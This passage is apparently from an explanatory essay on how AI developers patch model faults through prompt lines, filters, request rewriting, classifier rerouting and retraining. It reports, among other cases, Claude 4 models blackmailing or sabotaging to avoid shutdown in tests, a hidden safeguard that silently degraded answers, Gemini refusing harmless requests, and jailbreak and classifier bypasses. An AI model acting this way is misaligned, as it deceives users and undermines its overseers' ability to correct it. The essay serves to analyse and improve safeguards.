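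Some developers put much more effort than others into training models to follow system prompts. In the published format for DeepSeek's R1 model, the system prompt goes in front of the conversation with no marker of its own. Mu and colleagues took this as a sign that DeepSeek had not prioritized obedience to system prompts, and R1 did poorly on many of their tests.

In a few models, the system prompt seems to be the weaker place for an instruction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight open-weight models pairs of contradictory instructions, with one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. For comparison, it also put both in the user's message. Three models, including two from Google's Gemma 4 family, followed the system prompt more often than the comparison predicted. Two showed no effect, and three (two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B) followed it less often.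 A company running one of those last three might get better results if its software added the new instruction to each user's message instead.

### When the user wants something else

Mu and colleagues wanted to test prompts like those developers write, so they collected some from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, where people publish their own assistants. They set 14 aside for testing and wrote 239 messages to go with them, some of which conflicted with a rule in the prompt. One prompt tells the assistant to write only sales emails and not to engage with other topics. A user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks it for a cold email to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. GPT-4o declined, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, wrote the email.

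GPT-4o passed 65 per cent of these tests, and o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, passed 83 per cent. None of the messages used hacking tricks, though about half of the tests added a list of banned words to the prompt.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow system prompts better. They used 1,850 other prompts and about 18,500 messages, roughly half of which conflicted with the prompt. In the first stage, the model learned from GPT-4o's answers, along with other training data. The second stage used pairs of answers to the same message and made the model more likely to give the one that followed instructions better. The table gives the share of tests the model passed.

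| Test | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten messages | 47.3% | 66.9% |
| Earlier turns full of unrelated tasks | 61.9% | 81.0% |
| Users trying to break the rules of a game or security task | 54.9% | 83.2% |
| Attacks from a password-stealing contest | 55.5% | 78.5% |
| Format rules with no conflict | 66.2% | 83.8% |

These are large gains for a small model, and they put it ahead of GPT-4o mini on all five tests. It still failed a third of the handwritten ones. The first stage alone had cut its score on the unrelated-tasks test from 62 to 29 per cent, but the second stage raised it above 62.

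Models have improved since then. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 96.6 per cent when the request didn't conflict with it. With conflicting requests, GPT 5.4 followed it 98.3 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1 per cent and Qwen 3 235B only 60.4 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

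The averages combine very different results for different rules. Models kept to a permitted topic 97 per cent of the time, so a line telling the furniture shop's assistant to discuss only furniture should hold well. When the user wanted required details left out of a report, models still included them only 69 per cent of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 90 per cent of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53 per cent of the time.

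Firmer wording helped. McCauley and colleagues wrote some rules in a plain version and in a stricter one that also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. When users openly asked for a violation, average compliance with the rules rose from 78 per cent with the plain version to 93 per cent with the stricter one. This somewhat supports Askell's habit of writing such lines in absolute terms, although her capitals are a different kind of emphasis. With a third version that also prescribed the exact refusal, the average fell to 85 per cent, partly because the model then had two requirements to meet.

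### The arithmetic of many rules

Suppose a prompt contains 80 rules, the model follows each one 99 per cent of the time, and breaking one rule doesn't change the chance of breaking another. The chance that an answer follows all 80 is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. If the model follows each rule 95 per cent of the time, the chance is under 2 per cent.

| Rules that apply to the answer | Each kept 99.9% of the time | Each kept 99% | Each kept 95% |
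|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 77.4% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 81.8% | 35.8% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 66.9% | 12.9% |
| 80 | 92.3% | 44.8% | 1.7% |

The first column matters because most lines in a long prompt are irrelevant to most questions. When a customer asks about returning a sofa, the lines about mattress trials and Christmas deliveries don't apply. If only five of the shop's 80 rules apply and the model follows each one 99 per cent of the time, it will follow all five in 95 per cent of answers, provided that the other 75 don't distract it. Rules on tone, length and format apply to every answer, so adding more of those does the most to reduce the chance that an answer follows every rule.

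The calculation also assumes that rules fail independently. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested this on 15 models with prompts that combined up to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Pairs of rules averaged 0.067 on a scale where 0 means their failures are unrelated and 1 means they always fail together. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation, though less so for some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to follow or break rules together.

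The strongest model Vasileva tested, GPT-5.5, followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once a prompt contained seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. The rules were hard, however. Models failed about 30 per cent of the time when given just one, and few companies would need some of the rules, such as writing an essay without the letter e. The comparison between kinds of rule is therefore more useful than the overall failure rates. Compliance fell twice as fast for rules about structure, which a model has to keep track of while it writes, as for rules about words, and it barely fell for some simple yes-or-no rules. The shop's instruction to keep answers under fifty words is therefore more likely to fail in a prompt with many rules than its ban on mentioning 60 days.

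Planning the answer first did not help Vasileva's models. Letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed them to handle only one or two more rules.

### Tests with dozens or thousands of rules

Vasileva stopped at 12 rules, but a prompt full of quick fixes may contain many more. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how often an essay obeyed every rule.

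| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

This collapse is larger than multiplying the odds of keeping each rule would predict. Sonnet 5's score with ten rules implies that it kept each one about 99.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would have followed all 80 rules in about 60 per cent of its essays, but it never did. It therefore followed each rule less reliably as more were added, even though most of the added rules were easy. The task may exaggerate the problem, since fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is difficult for anyone.

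When Eliav's five models had 160 rules to follow, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Layout mattered even less for most models, so a company is unlikely to fix an overloaded prompt by turning it into a bulleted list.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) is an older study that is still cited as showing a general limit on instructions. It tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include up to 500 particular words. When given all 500, the best model included 68 per cent of them. The models also favoured instructions near the start of the list, so they would be less likely to follow a hotfix at the bottom of a long prompt.

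Newer models have passed that limit on this task. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models behaved much as before, but current models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words on a list of 5,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750.

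The same model, GPT-5.5, failed more than half of Vasileva's prompts with seven rules. Both results can be right, because including a listed word is about the easiest instruction to follow. The two tests also count success differently. A report that includes 99 per cent of 5,000 listed words scores very well on Arize's measure, even though it has broken 50 instructions. Arize concedes that its result doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long file.

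In *Instruction Capacity* (October 2026), Kutomanov tried to find a single number for how many instructions a model can follow. Each rule required the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so that all rules were equally hard and a program could check every replacement. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95 per cent of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The measurement is careful, with more than 640,000 checks, but Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024, so his figure does not establish a limit for current products.

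Prompts from real products are probably a better guide than any of these artificial tasks. Mu and colleagues found about five checkable rules per prompt in their collection. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on agent instructions averaging 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. It found that models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly and advised developers to split such tasks into smaller ones. According to Kutomanov's survey of earlier work, even the best model in that test fully followed fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions.

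A company that tests its own prompt can easily miss such failures if it uses a model to mark the answers. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's marking with that of a program that checked each rule exactly. With ten instructions, GPT-4o marked 66 per cent of answers as obeying all of them, but the program found that only 21 per cent did. A model can mark well if it is given precise criteria. Mu and colleagues gave theirs a list of the rules in each prompt, and its marking matched their own 94 per cent of the time.

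### Whether repeating a rule helps

Repeating an instruction can work, although Drew Breunig treats it as a warning sign. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a formatting rule alongside other work, such as arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. On the original task alone, each model followed the rule in 86 to 89 per cent of cases. With five arithmetic problems added, compliance fell to between 67 and 72 per cent. It rose to between 93 and 100 per cent when Mittal put the rule under a heading that called it important and added a reminder at the end to follow it.

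The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from the reminder, because it also added a heading and moved the rule out of the middle of a paragraph. The rules were also in the user's message rather than the system prompt, and the models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) are no longer new. But Kutomanov's survey describes a similar result from another study, where repeating all the requirements at the end in conversations of up to 20 turns raised obedience by 22 percentage points on average.

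This help matters most in long conversations, because each turn puts a line in the system prompt further from the model's next answer. Kutomanov cites a test of 50-turn conversations in which compliance with a single rule fell by more than 11 per cent from the first turn to the last, and compliance with several rules at once fell by more than 38 per cent. The shop's harness could add a short reminder about refunds to each new message, which would keep the rule close to the answer.

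The benefit also depends on when the rule applies. In Mittal's tests, compliance fell most for rules about the end of an answer, by as much as 50 percentage points, and barely changed for bans on words or commas. A ban applies at every word, but a model may have written several paragraphs by the time it should add a closing phrase. If the shop wants every answer to end with a link to its refund policy, it should use ordinary code to add the link.

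Reminders can reduce a model's accuracy. o4-mini's accuracy on a single arithmetic problem fell from 93 to 86 per cent when it had a prominent formatting rule to follow. Mittal tested one reminder, so her results don't justify stating a rule six or eight times, as some of the prompts Breunig collected do.

### Grok in July 2025

In the tests above, prompt lines fail because the model ignores them. They can also cause problems when a model follows them too closely, as happened with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI had already had trouble with an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI deliberately changed the prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

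At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software that prepares Grok's input. The update brought back a set of instructions that the company had stopped using. By the next day Grok was praising Hitler, posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, staff noticed the posts that morning and used ablations to trace them to three of the instructions. These were that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

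xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It then removed the old instructions, restructured the system so that they could not return in the same way, and said it would publish the new prompt. According to xAI, the lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in a thread.

If xAI is right about the cause, removing the lines was a repair rather than a workaround. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in *Groks instructies*, that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that Musk also blamed "a system prompt regression". The trouble began within hours of the update, which supports their explanation. But none of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews. They told the model to be blunt and to imitate the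 people it was talking to, and a model with different training might have done so without praising Hitler. xAI did not publish its ablation results, and an outsider can't tell how the old lines interacted with the one from the holiday weekend.

The incident also shows that deleting a line from a prompt may not get rid of it. A copy survived somewhere in xAI's software, and an unrelated update reactivated it. Obsolete code seems to have been reactivated in much the same way at Knight Capital. A company removing an old quick fix has to find every copy.

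Within days xAI changed a prompt again, this time for its new model, Grok 4. Users had noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, such as the war in Gaza, it often searched X for Musk's posts first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that nothing in the system prompt told it to do this. xAI said that the model, having no opinions of its own, looked for what the company or Musk had said. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about the earlier incident and answered "MechaHitler".

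Both faults were in the model's default behaviour, and xAI treated both by adding lines to the system prompt. By 13 July it had added a line about subjective questions, along with a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". By 15 July it had also added an instruction that answers must come from the model's independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In a separate line, xAI told Grok not to search for information about its own identity, and it later added the words "even when asked" (Willison, 2025). The addition suggests that the first wording left a gap, which is normal for a prompt written in a hurry.

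xAI published the new lines but no figures on how often Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before and after it added them. The closest thing to a result is an informal remark by Musk, who wrote on X that month that several hours of work on the system prompt had not been enough to overcome the underlying model. He was talking about Grok's political slant in general, and he had a new model to promote. Still, he had little reason to exaggerate how hard his own product was to control, and his experience fits Breunig's description of fighting the weights.

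### When a small failure rate matters

A system-prompt instruction that a model follows 98 per cent of the time is good enough to keep it from opening with "Certainly", but not to keep it from recommending dangerous doses of a medicine. Users have little reason to try to get around a tone instruction, but a user who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewording the request. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 50 has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. Even if the model followed the instruction 99.9 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of such users would succeed. Some models also follow the system prompt far less reliably under attack than in ordinary use. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, two Llama models almost entirely stopped following it when the user's message imitated a jailbreak (a message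 designed to get around a model's restrictions).

A fault's subject doesn't reliably show how serious it is. Flattery is a matter of tone, but in April 2025 ChatGPT flattered a user who had stopped taking medication, and two of the three Grok prompt lines at issue were about style. A company has to consider what the worst failures could do before it accepts a failure rate.

### Measurements that companies could publish

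These experiments test whether a rule holds against a user's request, or under a heavy workload and many other rules. A typical quick fix instead has to overcome a habit the model learned in training, such as flattery or mentioning goblins, when the user has asked for nothing unusual. Product companies could measure directly how well such fixes work, because they have the conversations, but they rarely publish figures. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code failed after weeks of testing, which suggests that some of those figures would be embarrassing.

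The most useful test would compare how often the fault occurs with and without the added system-prompt line, in the same model and the same week. For a harmless fault, the company could leave the line out for a small, random share of users. It should hide which prompt produced each answer from the people or program marking them. Comparing complaints before and after the change is less reliable, because people may stop complaining when the news coverage ends, or the company may have changed something else that week.

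Checking whether a line in the system prompt reduces a common fault doesn't require a large sample. If the line cuts the fault from 2 per cent of answers to 0.4 per cent, about 720 answers with the line and 720 without it would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. If the line cuts a rarer fault from one answer in 10,000 to one in 50,000, the company would need about 150,000 answers from each group. It also couldn't ethically withhold a safety line from real users, so it would have to replay stored conversations through both versions of the prompt. Even if a model passed 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

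The company would need to keep measuring after launch, because the studies of long conversations and crowded prompts give reasons to expect a line's effect to weaken. It would have to report the failure rate at the first and fiftieth turns, and repeat the comparison after adding other lines or changing the model. It should also count good answers that the line made worse. If prompt-level fixes hold well, the gap in failure rates between answers with and without the line should stay about the same across these conditions. If the gap shrinks within a few months while the fault remains common in answers without the line, the fix is losing its effect.

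## How well do filters, rewritten requests and rerouting hold?

A line in the system prompt works only if the model follows it. Filters, rewritten requests and rerouting don't depend on this, because other software applies them before the model receives a request or after it answers. If the furniture shop blocks every answer that has "refund" close to "60 days", no customer will see one. But the assistant may still tell a customer that they have two months to send a sofa back, and the filter won't block that.

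### A block that lasted at least eight years

A filter can block labels as well as words. Image software scores each photo against a long list of labels, such as "dog" or "beach", and the app uses the highest-scoring ones. Deleting a label from the list hides every mistake that involves it, but the model still makes them.

In 2015, Google's Photos app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. An engineer said the company was also "working on longer-term fixes", according to Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). More than two years later, Wired found that gorillas and some other primates were still missing from the app's vocabulary.

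For The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), reporters searched a collection of 44 images in Google Photos. The app found the cats and kangaroos but still found no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys.

Two former employees told the newspaper that Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it before launch. Hiding a label corrected neither mistake. Years later, according to someone who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests. The block in Photos had not prevented this fault, which Google fixed before release.

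Google may since have removed the original cause. It says it has diversified its image collections. When reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a newer product, Lens returned photos of other gorillas without naming the animal. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google could now tell primates from people but did not want to risk another error.

Google said it kept the block because the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, had supported removing the label "at least for a while", because few people need to search for gorillas and a racist error does real damage. This is a good argument for the block, but it also makes the block very hard to lift, because a manager has little to gain from risking such an error to restore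 a rarely needed search term. If Google tested the label on 3 million photos of people and found no errors, the true error rate could still be one in a million, which would mean 5,000 offensive labels among 5 billion photos.

Google Photos has since blocked other words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found in August that the app blocked searches of users' own photos for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints", even where cannabis is legal. The block presumably also affects gardeners looking for photos of weeds and carpenters looking for photos of wood joints when they search with those words.

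### Two blocked questions about liver tests

In January 2026, Google used a narrower block on AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Gregory (2026) reported in the Guardian article *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that one overview gave information about liver tests that experts called "dangerous" and "alarming". The overview listed normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with an abnormal result might have thought it was healthy.

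Google removed the summaries for two questions, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Two days after the Guardian's report, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither question produced a summary. But the Guardian had also tried the variations "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT means liver function test), according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded questions could still bring up a summary. Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context.

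A filter that blocks a list of exact questions misses other wordings of them. If people use five names for a medical test, four phrases for a normal range and three ways of opening the question, they can ask it in 60 ways, and blocking two leaves 58. The two blocked versions may be the most common, so the list could still prevent a large share of the bad answers. It will help least when people word the question unusually. Blocking all questions about medical tests would cover those cases too, but it would also remove every accurate summary about them.

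### Changing the request without telling the user

Rewriting software changes what the user typed before sending it to the model. It can act on any request that meets a condition, so it doesn't need a list of reported cases.

In July 2022, OpenAI adopted a fix of this general kind for its image generator, DALL-E 2, whose pictures of people had shown too little variety. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique, applied "at the system level", for requests that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI did not report how often the technique spoiled a picture.

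OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked. Users who tested DALL-E 2 suspected that the software was adding words to their requests. One of them, Woolf, said in NBC News' *No quick fix* that the rumoured method was to add "male", "female", "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian" at random. If so, a request for "a portrait of a firefighter" might reach the model as "a portrait of a firefighter, female". Users could check for added words by ending a request with "a person holding a sign that says", since the added word might then appear on the sign.

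A rewriting rule of this kind would work for firefighters, nurses and judges, which a word list could not do. It would go wrong when a request implies someone's race or gender without stating it. The rule would apply to "a medieval English king" just as it does to "firefighter", and a user who got a strange picture would have no way of knowing that the software had changed the request.

Google's Gemini app made errors like this in February 2024. Google wanted its images of people to show a wide range, but according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, it "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had paused all images of people three weeks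 after launching the feature. Google described its method as tuning and did not mention rewriting requests, so the case is evidence about applying one broad correction to every picture, whatever the method. The pause also blocked accurate pictures of people along with the embarrassing ones.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 June 2026. Vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, and everyone else got Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that check requests to Fable for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

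A classifier, unlike a word list, can recognise wordings that nobody anticipated. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks everything). The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

Even so, Amazon researchers soon found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on the technique,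 which would test the repair better.

The main protection against variations is what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that they still block a dangerous request that has been slightly reworded.

When a classifier has a wide margin, almost all the extra requests it blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous. A narrow classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will miss 10 dangerous requests and block about 1,000 harmless ones. A wider one that catches 99 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent will miss one dangerous request and block about 20,000 harmless ones. That may be reasonable if the dangerous request could help someone make a biological weapon. A company would need to weigh the trade-off differently for a racist label or a wrong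 refund period.

At launch, Fable switched models in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers saw more switching because their tests contained more science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place on about 8 per cent of the tasks in one set of tests, and that Fable's safeguards were triggered on about 35 per cent of another. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93 per cent with Opus's help but 56 per cent when the testers counted each refusal as a failure. The lower score matters to companies that use the model through the API, where a flagged request returns no answer unless the customer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the company charges for some blocked requests even when the user receives nothing.

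### Safeguards that Anthropic chose for speed

OpenAI does not attribute either workaround to a deadline in its accounts of ChatGPT's flattery and the goblins, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is good evidence that speed determined the choice, though not that Anthropic had a fixed date. The company presented early access as a benefit to users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, points out that just over a week before the launch, Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

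Goldman's article describes another safeguard. When Fable detected work on building advanced AI models, it deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and disclosed it in a 319-page document. Researchers objected within hours because users could no longer tell a poor answer from a sabotaged one, and Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible.

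*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, with few false alarms, and that it could ship one quickly. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would now openly send flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8.

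### What a separate layer makes possible

The advantage of Fable's classifiers is that Anthropic can change them without changing the model's weights. It can test a new classifier on stored requests and count the misses and false alarms before releasing it. For the August update, staff rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology, used them to produce new training examples and retrained only the classifier. The table gives the effects Anthropic reported in its announcements, in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

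| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Fewer than 5% of sessions switch models |
| 1 July | New classifier for the reported bypass | More false alarms in routine coding |
| August | Narrower biology rules | About 85% fewer biology switches |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users |
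| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than 5.1 |

If these percentages measure the same thing, cybersecurity blocks fell to about 16 per cent of their earlier level and biology blocks to about 9 per cent. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users already wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

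The safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on a coding test by about five points, even though the test contained no cybersecurity tasks, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). Rerouting also makes the fallback model part of the defence. Paddo reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on that model.

### Telling a deliberate layer from a stopgap

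The most useful question is whether the developer could fix the underlying cause instead. Google could have collected better training photos in 2015, so hiding a label was a stopgap. Fable's skill at finding software flaws is different because defenders need it as much as attackers do. Removing the skill from the model's weights would take it away from both, whereas a safeguard outside the model lets Anthropic offer the skill to vetted organisations under the Mythos name.

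It also matters whether a rule covers a category or only the specific cases people complained about. Google's two liver questions were plainly specific cases, while Fable's biology rules cover a category. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report falls in between because it was aimed at one technique but also catches ordinary debugging.

A deliberate layer should have an owner who counts both the requests it wrongly acts on and the ones it misses, and who keeps adjusting it. Users can help find these mistakes only if they know the layer exists. Fable's notice gives people a reason to report a wrongly blocked request, but someone whose request DALL-E 2 had silently rewritten would probably have blamed the model.

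By these criteria, Fable's classifiers are a deliberate design. Anthropic launched them with temporary settings and has been narrowing them since. Google's block on the "gorilla" label began as a stopgap and became policy because the company never found the label useful enough to risk bringing it back.

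## Is changing the model more reliable?

Retraining has real advantages over a prompt line, but it can fail too, and a hurried team can also take shortcuts during training. OpenAI's own training made ChatGPT flatter its users and mention goblins. These cases give some reason to doubt critics of prompt lines and filters, who often assume that retraining would have been the proper repair.

### What retraining can do that a prompt line cannot

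A correction to the weights reaches every product that uses the new version of the model, including products built by API customers such as the furniture shop. It also takes up no room in the prompt, which helps a company whose prompt is long.

Training can also change a general tendency that rules can't fully describe. An instruction against flattery might forbid praising the user's question, but the model can still admire a bad business plan or agree with a false claim. Training on enough varied examples can improve a model's behavior in situations that none of them covered. Mu and colleagues saw something like this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of system prompts and it then obeyed a different set more often.

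Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tried both kinds of fix on the same fault. They studied judge models, which decide whether another model's answer breaks a rule. In one case, an assistant had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke OpenAI's rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked OpenAI's whole rulebook, which includes the same rule. Every model they tested became less consistent as the list of rules grew, and the inconsistency was almost always toward leniency.

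Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but post-training a judge did. This favours retraining, but Liao and colleagues also made the judges more consistent by rewriting the rules more clearly, without changing the weights. A team whose first prompt line fails should try a clearer one before concluding that only retraining will work. Judging answers is also a narrower job than talking to customers, so the result may not apply to a fault like flattery.

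### Training on the reported cases

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of a training fix that fell short. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured the fault with three tests, each of which gave the model a goal and a different unethical way to achieve it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average.

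The researchers first tried the obvious fix, which was to train Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model turned down temptations much like those in the tests. The transcripts came from tens of thousands of scenarios that Claude had generated. This training reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent.

The researchers then had Claude write the sample answers with extra instructions in its system prompt, such as to be open about its uncertainty and opposed to deception, and removed those instructions before training. This is a form of context distillation. The new answers explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas the earlier ones had often ignored it. Training on the new answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

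The most efficient data looked much less like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user asks Claude for advice on an ethical dilemma, and Claude gives a careful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
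| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour and reasons | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data worked only because Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

The models in the last two rows had similar test scores, but the one trained on advice did best on a broader automated audit of behaviour. Training on cases like the tests improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour on audits that did not resemble the training. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is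 also more capable, so its training data may not explain the whole difference.

Once developers have trained a model on cases like those in a test, they can also no longer learn much about the underlying fault from a good score.

A product team can make the same mistake with users' complaints. In an invented example, a fault causes 10,000 bad answers a day, 4,000 of them to the kinds of question that users have complained about. Retraining on the complaints removes 98 per cent of those 4,000 but only 10 per cent of the rest, while adding a line to the prompt removes 60 per cent of each group.

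| Fix | Bad answers like the complaints | Other bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Retraining on the complaints | 80 | 5,400 | 5,480 |
| Prompt line | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |

If the team tests both fixes on the complaints, the prompt line will fail 20 times as often as retraining, even though it would give users fewer bad answers. With these numbers, retraining is better only if the complaints represent more than about 57 per cent of the fault.

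For some faults, training examples can cover nearly all the situations where the fault appears. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. The shop's refund period is also narrow, and a few hundred examples could cover most of the ways a customer might ask about it. But the researchers regarded blackmail as one sign of a much broader failure. They traced that failure to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted by itself with tools.

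### How far good training spreads

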